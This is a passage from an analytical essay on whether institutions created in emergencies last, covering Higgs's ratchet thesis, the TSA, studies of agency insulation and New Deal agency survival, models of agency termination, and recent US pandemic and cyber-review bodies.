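Suppose a government of size 100 is growing by 2% a year, so that without a crisis it would reach about 122 in ten years. A war pushes it up to 200, and by the end of those ten years cuts have brought it back to 140. This is a ratchet, because 140 is above the 122 it would have reached anyway. If the cuts had brought it down to 115, the government would be bigger than before the war but smaller than if the war had never happened. If it instead grows from 140 by only 1% a year, it falls back to the old path after about 14 years, and Higgs would call the episode temporary. Comparing a government's size before and after a crisis therefore can't establish a ratchet, though people often use that comparison.

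Higgs explains the rise and the incomplete fall separately. In an emergency, people want the government to act quickly and accept less debate about how. Officials also have a reason to choose methods that hide the cost. Paying enough to fill an army with volunteers would require very visible taxes, whereas a draft shifts much of the cost onto the draftees. Price controls and compulsory priorities for raw materials similarly hide costs, and they give the government new authority over the economy, which higher spending alone would not.

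Many scholars had already attributed the incomplete fall to officials and their clients, much as Kaufman did. Higgs thought this explanation was partly right but too narrow, because crises also changed statutes, court rulings and, above all, beliefs. People who had lived under wartime controls found that elections and churches carried on as before, and some had benefited from the controls. By the next emergency, measures that had once seemed alarming had a precedent.

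Outside the United States, the evidence is disputed. The economist Tyler Cowen offered Sweden as a counterexample, since it built a large state without fighting in either world war. One reader replied in the discussion at Econlib's *Cowen and Crisis* (2014) that Sweden went through those crises anyway, and that its figures show a change of trend in the 1930s and only partial retrenchment after the Second World War. This is a fair point about Sweden, but it makes the theory harder to test, because few countries are left for comparison if neutral ones count as having had the crisis. Another reader noted that some important steps, including the US income tax amendment, came just before the First World War.

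Government growth is hard to measure even within the United States. The Independent Institute puts the US government of the 1980s at three to six times its size in 1900 by the conventional measures. But by a later Independent Institute count, federal employment rose only from 1.9 million in January 1950 to 3 million in June 2024. The population more than doubled over those years, so the number of federal employees per resident fell by roughly 30%. Higgs would answer that the ratchet concerns how much the government has authority to do, which staff and spending measure badly. That seems right, but there is no agreed index of authority, so it is hard to say what evidence would show that the ratchet had failed.

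### The Transportation Security Administration

Airport security in the United States after 11 September 2001 fits both Kaufman's account and Higgs's. Until then, airlines hired private contractors to screen passengers. In November 2001 Congress made screening a federal job, created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to do it, and gave the agency a year to put its own screeners into the airports. In 2003 the TSA moved from the Department of Transportation to the new Department of Homeland Security and kept its name and duties.

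Several groups gained from this. Airlines got rid of an unpopular task and much of the blame if it went wrong, although they paid a special charge towards the cost until 2014. Screeners became federal employees and voted for a union in 2011. Scanner makers gained one very large customer. Elected politicians also had a reason to leave the agency alone, since few would want to have voted for weaker checks shortly before an attack.

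Most of the growth in staff came at the beginning. A 2011 report by Republican members of the House of Representatives compared about 16,500 private screeners before the attacks with more than 65,000 TSA employees ten years later. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the second number includes managers and other staff. The TSA already had more than 50,000 screeners in early 2003, and Congress then capped it for some years at the equivalent of 45,000 full-time posts. So the agency grew sharply, shrank a little and stayed far above the old level, close to the pattern Higgs described.

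Passengers pay part of the cost of screening through a security fee. It began in 2002 at $2.50 for each flight, up to $5 for a one-way trip. In 2013 Congress set a flat fee of $5.60 for each one-way trip, starting in July 2014. This more than doubled the fee for a direct flight but raised it by only 12% for a trip with a connection, while prices in general had risen by about 30% since 2002. Congress also directed part of the money towards reducing the federal deficit, so a Congress that abolished the fee would have to find that money elsewhere.

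Critics doubt that the TSA achieves enough to justify all this. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons and explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no good evidence that TSA officers could pick out dangerous passengers by their behaviour. The TSA had spent about $900 million since 2007 on a programme that relied on their doing so. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls measures of this kind "security theater", meaning that they make people feel safer without doing much to protect them.

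The TSA's defenders can point out that hijackers have not repeated the September 2001 attacks in the United States, and that screeners find thousands of guns a year in carry-on bags. Neither fact settles whether screening prevents attacks, because locked, strengthened cockpit doors and passengers who now expect to fight back may each have done more to stop hijackings. But covert tests, which measure how often screeners miss something, can't show how many would-be attackers never tried.

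Whatever the TSA's true value, the leaked test results did not seriously threaten its survival. The Secretary of Homeland Security replaced its acting head and ordered more training. In 2025 two Republican senators introduced a bill to abolish the agency, but even the bill would have had private companies screen passengers under federal oversight.

People choose the TSA as an example because it still exists. The same attacks led the Defense Department's research agency to open an Information Awareness Office in 2002 to look for terrorists in large collections of personal data. Congress ended its funding the next year after an outcry over privacy. The office had few allies outside the government and provided no service that the public would quickly miss. Even so, some of its research continued in other agencies.

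### Powers that outlast their agencies

That research met a fairly typical fate. Lewis notes that when Congress closes an agency, it usually moves the agency's functions elsewhere. In 1995, for example, it abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and other carriers, and created the Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. The high rate of agency closures therefore doesn't refute Higgs, whose argument is about the scope of government. A ratchet in government powers also doesn't show that any particular agency will last.

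Higgs's own cases show that the policies and powers created in an emergency can outlast its agencies. The War Labor Board of the First World War, which settled disputes between employers and workers, supported the right to join a union and bargain collectively. The board closed soon after the war. Congress wrote nearly the same rights into law in 1933, and again in 1935 after the Supreme Court struck down the first law. In 1917 Congress gave the president power over dealings in gold and foreign exchange to use against wartime enemies. Franklin Roosevelt used that power sixteen years later to close the country's banks for a few days during a financial panic.

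A legal power can survive the quiet years because it costs almost nothing to keep. It needs no salaries, and a president can use it on the day it is wanted. A public health laboratory cannot identify a new virus if its staff leave and its equipment goes out of date, even if the law that set it up remains in force. The case that emergency-built institutions stay is strongest for legal powers and for services that people use every day, such as airport screening. It is much weaker for a team whose main work is to be ready for an event that may not come for another twenty years.

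## The view that founding rules decide: evidence from the New Deal agencies

People who found an institution during an emergency often know that attention will move on and that their opponents may soon hold office. They cannot prevent either, but for a few months they control the institution's design. Some political scientists think the rules they write in that period largely decide how long the institution lasts.

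### Why founders tie their successors' hands

The best-known version of this argument is in political scientist Terry Moe's 1989 chapter "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure". A coalition that wins power can create an agency and tell it what to do, but any easy way of steering the agency that it keeps for itself will also be available to opponents who win power later. So founders who expect to lose power eventually have a reason to give up some control over the agency, provided their successors lose it too.

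Wikisum's *Moe*, an archived set of graduate students' notes on the chapter, lists the main methods. Founders can write detailed laws that leave the agency little discretion, or make it follow court-like procedures. They can staff it with professionals, who tend to resist interference, and limit the number of political appointees. They can also give it "a safe location in the scheme of government". Moe thought founders would never choose some of these designs on technical grounds. Rigid rules make an agency slow to change course, which is a drawback in a body that exists to handle surprises.

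Founders usually have to compromise with their opponents, though, and may have to accept features that weaken the agency, such as extra rights to appeal and delay, or openings for later politicians to intervene. Presidents then add their own arrangements because they want agencies they can direct. Moe concluded that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective". If that is right, some of the protections that help an agency last also make it less effective from the start.

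*Power and Political Institutions* (Moe, 2005) describes a related argument by Murray Horn about why legislators insulate agencies from later political change. Interest groups offer legislators campaign money and other support in return for an agency that serves their interests, but they offer less if the next legislature might cancel the benefit. Insulating the agency therefore makes the legislators' promise worth more. Moe also explains why this protection tends to hold in the United States. So many people can stop a new law that blocking one is much easier than passing one. Even if creating an agency took a strong coalition, a weaker or quite different one can save it later.

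*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) points out a gap in this view. Founders insulate an agency because they fear losing elections, but if they lose, the new majority can repeal the insulation along with the agency. Formal insulation is therefore weak in two-party parliamentary systems, where a majority government can pass most of what it wants. Founders there do better to distribute benefits early and widely and help the recipients organise.

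Lewis thinks insulated US agencies last mainly because Congress continues to tolerate them. An ordinary agency's policies can swing with each new president, but an agency with some protection from the president stays closer to the middle of Congress, where opinion moves more slowly. Congress therefore has less reason to abolish it. This is plausible, but Lewis had no measure of policy that worked across the whole government, so he assumed this step instead of testing it.

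Harry Truman's career shows how much the case for insulating agencies from politics depends on who is in office. As a senator in the late 1930s, he wanted an independent commission to regulate the nation's waterways, because "transportation should be no political football". As president a decade later, he complained that transport policy was incoherent and came to support a single department for it.

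This theory grew out of ordinary lawmaking. *Crisis in Bureaucracy*, a law article about homeland security, sets out to update it for laws passed in response to a crisis. A crisis could plausibly strengthen or weaken an agency's founding design. Frightened voters make it risky for opponents to obstruct, so founders may get a stronger agency than usual. But founders in a hurry may settle for the weaker protection of an executive order.

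### What Lewis found

About 41% of the agencies in Lewis's first study survived to the end of 1997. Lewis estimated that, in any given year, an agency based on a statute was about half as likely to end as one based on executive action. Kaufman had found no difference between the two.

The 2004 article uses nearly the same agencies and adds other protections. Some agencies have leaders who serve fixed terms. Some have party limits, meaning that only so many members of the governing board may come from the same party. Congress has also exempted some from the usual White House review of their budget requests. Lewis modelled the logarithm of an agency's lifespan, $T$, as a sum of such features. Leaving out several terms, the estimate is

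$$\ln T = 2.26 + 0.49\,S + 0.43\,F + 1.16\,P - 0.69\,B + \dots + 1.39\,\varepsilon$$

where $S$, $F$, $P$ and $B$ equal 1 if the agency has a statute, fixed terms, party limits or a board at its head, and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. Because the left-hand side is a logarithm, each feature multiplies the typical lifespan. An agency with none of them has a median life of $e^{2.26}$, or about 9.6 years. A statute multiplies that by $e^{0.49} \approx 1.6$, which gives about 16 years.

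Design details matter most for agencies run by boards. Agencies created by statute have a median life of 16 years with a single head, but about 8 with a board. Fixed terms for board members raise that to 12 years, and also limiting how many members can come from one party raises it to about 38. So a founder who chooses a board because it sounds independent, but lets the president dismiss its members at will, has probably made the agency easier to close.

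Exemption from budget review had an even larger effect. About 60% of the exempt agencies could be expected to last fifty years, compared with about 20% of the others. According to Boin and colleagues' summary of Lewis's 2003 book, agencies outside the existing bureaucratic structure also had a lower risk of termination.

These estimates are not equally solid. Only 23 agencies had party limits. The coefficient for fixed terms is 0.43 with a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be chance, and Lewis counts it as significant only by a lenient test. Lewis also cites research by Snyder and Weingast on the National Labor Relations Board, whose members serve fixed terms. Presidents gained control of it through appointments in about two years on average. (In 2025 President Trump went further and dismissed members of several such commissions before their terms were up.)

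Lewis puts the survival advantage of agencies created by statute at 10 to 15 percentage points over fifteen years and 20 to 30 points over fifty. The fifty-year figure also looks too high. The published coefficients fit the fifteen-year range, but they can't produce a gap of more than about 14 points at any age.

The bigger worry is that insulated agencies may survive for another reason. An agency with powerful clients is likely to get a statute and a well-protected board, and those clients will also defend it later. Lewis could not measure their support directly, so used the type of work an agency does as a rough substitute. Regulators had about a 48% chance of lasting fifty years, against 25% for other agencies, and being a regulator added more to an agency's expected life than either a statute or fixed terms did.

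A small part of this evidence concerns emergencies. Lewis classed an agency as temporary if its founding documents said so, or if it had a time-bound purpose such as a war or an economic crisis. Nineteen agencies in the main model fell into this group, and seventeen had ended by 1997. Their estimated lifespan is less than a quarter of that of other agencies with the same design. But the group would exclude an agency that its founders created in a crisis and meant to keep.

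### Sixty-three organisations from one emergency

Boin and colleagues came closer to testing emergency-built institutions. They followed the 63 federal organisations that Franklin Roosevelt's government created during the Great Depression, between 1933 and 1936, through to 2007. All 63 began in the same economic crisis, under the same president and with the same party controlling Congress, so those conditions can't explain why some lasted longer than others. The founders also had little experience of designing agencies and were in a hurry, much like the founders of most crisis bodies since.

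Sixteen of the organisations still existed in 2007, including the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Thirty-four, or 54%, lasted no more than 12 years, while twenty, including the sixteen survivors, lasted at least 50. Only nine ended between those ages, so a New Deal body that got through its first 12 years had a good chance of becoming permanent.

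The founders' own party carried out most of the closures. Democrats held both the presidency and Congress for 83% of them, and the 34 bodies that ended early never faced a Republican president or a Republican Congress. Ronald Reagan, who promised to cut back the bureaucracy, closed none of them. This fits poorly with Moe's argument that insulation protects an agency from its founders' opponents. Many New Deal bodies ended because their supporters no longer saw a need for them. Insulation may still protect an agency from its supporters, since it makes closure harder for everyone, but that is a different argument from Moe's, which is about elections.

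The raw averages nevertheless look much as the founding-rules view predicts. The table shows how long bodies with and without each feature lasted on average. Sixteen bodies still existed in 2007, when the count stops, so the longer averages are too low.

| Feature | Bodies with it | Average life with it (years) | Average life without it (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by law | 25 | 36.9 | 22.8 |
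| Created by executive or departmental order | 8 | 8.5 | 31.3 |
| Outside any existing organisation | 27 | 35.9 | 22.8 |
| Board or commission at its head | 30 | 33.7 | 23.6 |
| Sunset clause | 11 | 21.6 | 29.8 |
| Relief organisation | 8 | 8.1 | 31.3 |

(The 30 bodies that fit neither of the top two rows had some other or less clear legal origin.)

The gap for executive and departmental orders is large, but it rests on only eight bodies. The gap for relief organisations, which dealt with the poverty and unemployment of the 1930s, also rests on eight, and the two groups overlap. Roosevelt used executive orders to create the Works Progress Administration and the National Youth Administration, both of which gave work or training to people without jobs. The government would probably have closed both agencies, whatever their legal basis, once the war economy absorbed the unemployed.

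### Orders, statutes and end dates

Boin and colleagues separated the effects of these features with a regression that compares bodies of the same age and estimates how much each feature multiplies the hazard rate when the others stay the same. Neither legal basis nor a sunset clause had a statistically significant effect.

These estimates are too imprecise to support strong conclusions. In the fullest model, an executive or departmental order roughly doubled the hazard, but the 95% range calculated from the published standard error runs from 0.8 times to 4.8 times, or from a slight benefit to a very serious handicap. A sunset clause multiplied the hazard by about 1.7, with a range from 0.7 to 4. A statute multiplied it by an estimated 1.4, which would mean more risk than for bodies with other or unclear origins, but the range again easily includes 1, which would mean no difference.

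Comparing the two estimates for legal basis suggests that a body created by order faced about 1.4 times the risk of one created by law. Lewis's much larger dataset implies a factor of about two, which the New Deal data are too thin to confirm or rule out. The result gives reason to doubt that a statute was decisive for these 63 bodies, but it is weak evidence that statutes are useless.

The eleven bodies with sunset clauses lasted more than twenty years on average, even though an end date seems like the most direct instruction a founder can give. Boin and colleagues offer several guesses about why, but their study has no evidence to choose between them. Critics may not bother to attack a body that seems due to close anyway. Staff who know the date have a strong incentive to become indispensable before it arrives. And founders may have included some clauses only to reassure sceptics while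 the body was getting started.

### Protection that changes with age

The clearest effects in the New Deal study are ones that change direction as a body gets older. Boin and colleagues call a body independent if it sits outside every existing department or agency. In their fullest model, independence changes the logarithm of the hazard at age $t$ by

$$1.987 - 1.171 \ln t$$

Raising $e$ to the power of this expression gives the ratio of the two risks. In year 1, $\ln t$ is 0, so the ratio is $e^{1.987} \approx 7.3$, and an independent body is about seven times as likely to close as a similar body inside a department. The risks are equal when the expression is zero, at $\ln t = 1.987/1.171 \approx 1.70$, or about 5.5 years. In year 20, $\ln t$ is about 3.0 and the expression is about −1.52, so the ratio is $e^{-1.52} \approx 0.2$, and the independent body's risk is about a fifth of the departmental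 body's.

For bodies headed by a board or commission, the corresponding expression is $3.447 - 1.851 \ln t$, which crosses zero at about 6.5 years. The table gives both ratios at several ages.

| Age in years | Risk of an independent body, relative to one inside a department | Risk of a body with a board, relative to one without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 31 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
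| 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A plausible explanation for this pattern is that a new office inside a department has a cabinet secretary to defend it and a share of an established budget, whereas a new independent body has to find its own supporters. Twenty years later, the independent body has found them, but the office is still vulnerable to internal reorganisation. If this explanation is right, founders who choose independence should expect the first five or six years to be the most dangerous. *Political Learning from Rare Events* puts the peak risk for US agencies in general at about the same age.

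But this reversal could also occur because fragile bodies close early, which can make age look protective. If half of the independent bodies had a 40% chance of closing each year and the other half had a 1% chance, while bodies inside departments had a steady 7% chance, the average risk among surviving independent bodies would start at nearly three times the departmental risk and fall below it by the fifth year.

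Some of the agencies that the New Deal created outside the cabinet departments survived, and others did not. The National Recovery Administration, which drew up codes of fair competition for industry, ended in 1935 after the Supreme Court struck down the law behind it. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which builds dams and sells electricity, still exists. Both were independent of the departments, so independence seems unlikely to explain why one ended and the other survived.

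### How much weight the New Deal numbers can bear

The figure of 7.3 for year 1 is very uncertain, since its standard error gives a 95% range from about 1 to about 50. For boards, the year 1 range is 1.3 to more than 700, so a founder can learn almost nothing from it except that boards probably didn't help at first. Going by the founding and closing dates, only three of the 63 bodies ended within about a year, so the estimates for that age depend heavily on the smooth curve that the model fits through all the later years. The turning points at 5.5 and 6.5 years are too imprecise for planning to the nearest year, and probably even to the nearest few years.

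The analysis also uses too many variables for the number of closures. The fullest model estimates twenty coefficients from 47 closures, or between two and three closures per coefficient. A common rule of thumb in medical statistics is about ten events per coefficient. Models with so few events often fit chance patterns in the particular data.

The results on distance from the president suggest that this may have happened. With controls similar to Lewis's, Boin and colleagues first reproduced his finding. Each step away from the president on a five-point scale cut the hazard by about 20%. The effect was no longer significant when they added controls for the type of organisation and whether it did relief work. When they let the effect of distance vary with an organisation's age, distance raised the hazard for the first 4.4 years and lowered it afterwards.

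Boin and colleagues also tried a simpler coding, insulation, which measures nearly the same thing as independence. They report the opposite pattern for it, with insulation protecting an agency at first and becoming a liability after about 14 years. An effect that reverses with age needs a time term in the model, like the $\ln t$ term for independence, but the published table has none for insulation, so readers can't check the 14-year figure. Boin and colleagues prefer the simpler coding on statistical grounds. But since the two measures of a president's reach imply opposite effects in the first few years, it seems safest not to rely on either for that period.

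Some of the 47 endings are debatable as well. The study counts the Federal Housing Administration as ending in 1965, when it became part of a new housing department, but it still insures mortgages under its old name. Federal Prison Industries, listed as ending in 1940, still runs factories in federal prisons. A looser definition of an ending would have produced more such cases. With so few endings, reclassifying three or four could noticeably change the results.

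Boin and colleagues recorded whether each New Deal agency had a board, but not whether its members served fixed terms or came from both parties. In Lewis's data, boards with these features last about 38 years, compared with about 8 for boards without them. The New Deal finding that boards are a liability at first may therefore combine weak boards that closed quickly with strong ones that lasted. A study that recorded members' terms could test this.

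All 63 New Deal bodies come from one country and one unusual period, when the federal government was taking on new tasks. Even so, founding rules can't explain the whole outcome, because too many well-protected bodies closed early and too many exposed ones flourished. Boin and colleagues conclude that founders should leave a body room to adapt, but they did not measure adaptation or test whether it helped.

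## The view that later politics and performance decide

On this last view, how long an institution lasts depends on later politics and performance, and its founding rules only make closing it slower or more awkward. Founders lose control of an institution soon after they create it. Other people win elections, set its budget and judge how well it works, and its own managers may change what it does.

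### Who is in power

In the review by Kuipers and colleagues, six of eight tests link political turnover to lower survival, and the other two show no effect. The evidence is weaker for unfriendly governments, meaning those of a different political colour from the body's creators, with two of five tests linking them to lower survival. Three of the review's twelve studies use nearly the same American agencies, so there is less independent evidence than these counts suggest.

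In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis analysed 398 of the agencies in Lewis's data, leaving out temporary ones. An agency's hazard rate was about 1.6 times as high when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. A new majority in the House of Representatives made no clear difference by itself. The published coefficients imply that when one party held both the presidency and Congress, an agency created while the other party held both had about 3.5 times the hazard rate of one created while the same party held both.

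The Office of Technology Assessment is an example of later politics deciding whether an institution survives. It had expanded into subjects such as health care, which many Republicans thought was outside its remit. Democratic majorities tolerated this for years, but Republicans closed the office soon after they won Congress.

The New Deal bodies don't fit this view, since 83% of their closures came while Democrats controlled both the presidency and Congress. Roosevelt himself ended the Works Progress Administration in 1943.

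Budgets matter too, though the findings differ by country. Carpenter and Lewis found that US agencies were safer when the federal deficit was large. Their explanation is that closing an agency costs money at first, and most of its programmes usually continue elsewhere. The finding is fragile, because the effect shrinks and loses statistical significance in one of their main models once they account for how many new agencies the government created that year. Park found no effect of budget pressure in South Korea. In Britain, Greasley and Hanretty found that high public debt protected very young and older agencies but endangered those in their third to seventh years. For an institution built in an emergency, those may well be the years when the government is paying off debt from the crisis.

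### Learning from rare failures

Carpenter and Lewis also wanted to explain why an agency's risk of termination might rise for some years and then fall. They argue that politicians don't know at first whether they have created a good agency. It may bungle its work or pursue aims that its creators never wanted. Politicians know roughly how often agencies in general do these things, but they can learn about a particular agency only by watching it. Successes and small daily failures rarely make the news, so nearly all the evidence comes from occasional scandals and accidents.

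In the model, these bad events arrive at random, at an average rate that differs between agencies. Let $Z(t)$ be the total damage an agency has done to politicians by age $t$, and $\lambda$ the damage that an average agency does in a year. Leaving out a constant, politicians keep track of

$$S(t) = Z(t) - \lambda t$$

which is how much worse than average the agency has been so far. They close it the first time $S(t)$ rises above a certain threshold. The threshold is higher than the cost of closing the agency, because politicians can hardly ever recreate an agency they have closed, and so it is worth waiting for more evidence.

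Suppose the average agency has one scandal every four years, each scandal does one unit of damage, and the threshold is 2. An agency with two scandals in its first year ends that year with a score of 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 and survives. If a third comes at the end of year three, the score is 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 and the agency closes. If the third scandal had come at the end of year eight, the score would have been only 1. So very few agencies close at once, and some never reach the threshold. The worst ones close after a few years, and the risk of closure then falls because most of those left are fairly good.

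The data fit this story loosely. When Carpenter and Lewis estimated the risk separately for each year of age, year five was riskier than year one, but the difference was barely significant, even at the lenient 10% level. Year two was about as risky as year five. Their smooth curves put the peak between five and twelve years, and they conclude that twelve is the best estimate.

A second dataset shows a similar rise and fall in the risk of termination. Van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining the survival of public organizations*, followed 142 US federal agencies outside the cabinet departments from 1933 to 2011. Their basic model implies that agencies between three and nine years old had about 3.3 times the risk of younger agencies, and about 3.6 times the risk of those between nine and eighteen. They chose the age bands that best fitted the data, which probably exaggerates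 the contrast.

Neither dataset shows that learning causes the pattern. Carpenter and Lewis accept that the curve would look the same if agencies were safe under their founders and then slowly sought new supporters. Their model predicts that closures come soon after scandals, which would help separate the two explanations, but they did not test this. Some agencies have certainly been closed after poor performance. In 1989, after a wave of failures among the savings and loan associations that the Federal Home Loan Bank Board regulated, Congress abolished the board and divided its duties among other bodies, two of them new. But performance is not among the thirteen factors that Kuipers and colleagues compare across studies. The claim that performance decides survival is plausible, but it is the least tested part of this view.

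### When success is a disaster that does not happen

Taken literally, the model implies that a body guarding against rare disasters becomes harder to close with every year that passes without a scandal, because each one lowers its score. In the example above, twelve clean years bring the score down to −3, and it would then take six scandals in quick succession to close the agency.

A year without a disaster is weak evidence of whether a disaster body works. Only a pandemic can test a pandemic office's plans. Suppose half of all such offices are good and half are useless. After ten years without a pandemic, they all have the same clean record, and a politician should still put the chance that any one of them is good at 50%. If pandemics come once in twenty years on average, an office has a 78% chance of getting through its first five years without one, and a 37% chance of getting through its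 first twenty. Carpenter and Lewis expect the risk of abolition to peak later for agencies that are hard to observe. For a disaster body, the peak might come just after its first real test.

An agency that *prevents* disasters is even harder to judge, since a year when it stopped an outbreak looks just like a year when there was nothing to stop. In the model, the benefit of having an agency is also fixed, so politicians only worry about whether it misbehaves. This leaves out the politician who decides after ten quiet years that the agency isn't needed. That seems to me the greater danger, given Healy and Malhotra's finding that preparedness spending wins no votes.

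Between disasters, exercises and outside inspections could provide some evidence of how well an institution performs. But they can also lead to a public failure that would not otherwise have happened, so managers who want their institution to survive have a reason to keep the tests easy.

### Competition between agencies

An agency's survival may also depend on how many other agencies exist. Sociologists who study populations of restaurants, newspapers and other businesses have found that, beyond a certain number, each new business makes all of them more likely to fail. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues argue that public bodies likewise compete for limited money and political support.

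The number of agencies in their data varied between 47 and 75. The estimated risk was lowest at 66 agencies, a number the United States reached in 1973 and has not gone below since. At 75, the risk was about 1.5 times as high. Agencies founded when there were many others also had a higher risk for as long as they existed. This is a disadvantage for institutions built in an emergency, since a large crisis tends to produce several at once.

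This evidence is fairly weak. The term in the model that makes risk rise again at high numbers is 0.47 with a standard error of 0.26, which falls just short of significance by the usual two-sided test. The model also uses only one count per year, and that count has been high since 1973, so other changes in American government since then could have had the same effect.

Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues found that crowding raised an agency's risk of closure almost entirely after the president who founded it had left office. They estimated that an increase from 70 agencies to 75 then multiplied the risk by 23. That can't be right as a practical estimate. If the risk at 70 were the average 1.5% a year, about a third of all agencies would close every year at 75, and closures never came close to that rate. It is more believable that an agency is vulnerable once its founder has gone. This could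 explain some closures under Truman, who belonged to Roosevelt's party but had not created his agencies, though it can't explain the closures Roosevelt made himself.

### Does it help to change the mission?

Many scholars of public administration believe that agencies survive by adapting. This belief is easy to confirm in hindsight. An agency that has lasted fifty years has surely changed in some way, and a historian can call that change adaptation and explain any closure as a failure to adapt enough.

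Simple counts of mission changes are misleading because agencies that last longer have more time to make changes. If every agency changes its mission once every five years, one that lasts fifty years will make ten changes and one that lasts five years will make one, even if the changes have no effect on survival. A fair test has to compare agencies year by year, including only those that still exist.

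In *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) made that comparison for the same 142 agencies, 74 of which had ended by 2011. They read each agency's yearly entry in the US government's official manual and recorded every purpose it added or dropped. Forty-two agencies never changed their mission, and thirteen changed it at least twenty times. Overall, mission change made no significant difference to survival. This result also contradicts a rival theory that stable organisations last longer because people find them reliable.

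The timing of a mission change did seem to matter. An agency that changed its mission one year before Congress passed a new law about the agency had about seven times the usual risk of termination, and one that changed two years before had about four times the usual risk. A change two years after a new law cut the risk by almost 90%. Boin and colleagues conclude that agencies do better to wait for a clear order than to change their missions before one comes.

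I doubt that the results support this advice. A change counts as "proactive" only if a law followed it. That group therefore excludes any agency that changed early, satisfied its critics and so avoided a new law, which would be the best example of successful early adaptation. An agency may also rewrite its mission because it is already in trouble and its managers know that Congress is preparing to act.

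The numbers are also small. The published averages and correlations imply that about five agencies ended in years with a change two years ahead of a law, where the average rate would give fewer than one. For changes two years after a law, they imply about one ending, roughly what the average rate would give. The large protective effect therefore depends on how the model separates several kinds of timing that often overlap.

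### Flexible rules or a large staff

*Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) found no clear link between an international organisation's survival and founding-treaty provisions meant to help it cope with shocks, such as withdrawal clauses, loosely worded mandates, and amendment or sunset clauses. The study covered 150 organisations that existed at some time between 1815 and 2014. Thirty-six had died, sixteen had given way to a successor and nine had become part of another organisation. Organisations with majority voting had a higher risk of death at first and a lower one after about twelve years, a reversal much like the one for New Deal boards.

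Staff numbers were much more strongly linked to survival. Organisations with more than fifty staff were about a ninth as likely to die at any given time as smaller ones, with a 95% range from about a fiftieth to three-fifths. Only four large organisations in the sample died, including the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. A large staff can find compromises between governments or look for new supporters. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency campaigned for other governments to give more.

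Some of the link between staff size and survival may come from how Debre and Dijkstra measured staff. They used figures from each organisation's last year in the data, but exact figures existed for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of those without them had failed. They classed an organisation as small if they found no sign of a sizeable staff in historical sources, which made failed organisations more likely to count as small whatever their real size. They also checked older yearbooks and found that few organisations crossed the fifty-person line over time. But governments also give more staff to organisations they value, and would probably keep those anyway.

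### Surviving as something else

A body that adapts successfully may stop doing what its founders wanted. Australia set up its Wheat Board in 1939, at the start of the Second World War, to buy and sell the country's wheat. Farmers came to respect it, and much later it became a commercial grain exporter, AWB Limited. Kuipers and colleagues describe its history as a slow drift that ended in a scandal over its dealings with Iraq under the UN's Oil-for-Food programme. By then the board had outlasted the war by some sixty years, largely by becoming a different kind of organisation.

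A body that guards against a rare danger is tempted to move to a problem that people are worried about now, as FEMA, the US disaster agency, did when it turned towards terrorism after 2001. In survival statistics, such a move counts as a success even if nobody still works on the original risk. Boin and colleagues' mission data could help here, because it records the purposes that agencies dropped. They counted all removals alike, but a researcher could check the same manuals to see how many surviving agencies still list their original purpose.

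## Does a law protect a body better than an executive order?

Lewis found that a statute roughly halves an agency's yearly risk of ending, but the data left out the smallest offices. After an epidemic or a cyberattack, governments often create a small office or part-time board. Three recent US bodies of this kind have different legal origins, and all three have lost their staff or members at least once since 2018.

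| Body | Crisis behind it | Legal basis | How it lost its people | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Council health directorate | Ebola, 2014–16 | The president's own arrangement of White House staff | Merged into another unit in 2018, restored in 2021, empty from July 2025 | One bioresponse director, appointed in July 2026 |
| Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy | COVID-19 | Act of Congress, 2022 | Staff gone by the end of June 2025 | One official from July 2026, who got another job at the end of November |
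| Cyber Safety Review Board | SolarWinds breach, 2020 | Executive order, 2021 | Members dismissed in January 2025 | Bills in Congress for a successor |

### The health directorate

The National Security Council (NSC) coordinates US foreign and security policy for the president. Congress created the council in 1947, but each president decides how to organise most of its staff. During the West African Ebola epidemic, Barack Obama appointed a temporary "Ebola czar" to coordinate the departments. Afterwards, his administration set up a standing directorate for global health security and biodefence, with a senior director who worked on such threats full time.

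Donald Trump's first administration kept the directorate for more than a year. In May 2018 John Bolton, the new national security adviser, reorganised the NSC staff. The directorate's head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left, and Bolton merged the unit into a larger one that also dealt with the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

Few people outside the field noticed until COVID-19 arrived. In March 2020 Beth Cameron, the directorate's first head, argued in the Washington Post that closing it had contributed to the slow American response, because the White House no longer had a senior official whose whole job was to spot an outbreak and press the departments to act early. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged unit, replied in the same newspaper that nobody had dissolved the office. He said that Bolton had trimmed a bloated staff and that the health specialists gained from working beside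 experts on biological weapons. Some work did continue. The administration published a national biodefence strategy in September 2018, and Trump signed an order on modernising flu vaccines a year later.

Morrison and Cameron were partly arguing about different things. Morrison was defending the specialists' work, most of which could survive a merger, while Cameron was objecting to the loss of a senior post. The popular claim that Trump fired the whole pandemic team is exaggerated. But Morrison didn't really address Cameron's complaint, since a senior director who is also responsible for nuclear proliferation has less time for a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. No one knows how much difference a dedicated director would have made in January 2020. The early failures also had other causes, including faulty CDC test kits.

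Joe Biden restored the directorate in January 2021 and brought Cameron back to lead it. Briefly's *How Trump Threw Out the Pandemic Playbook* describes the same closure and restoration. Neither the closure nor the restoration required a vote in Congress.

### The office that Congress required

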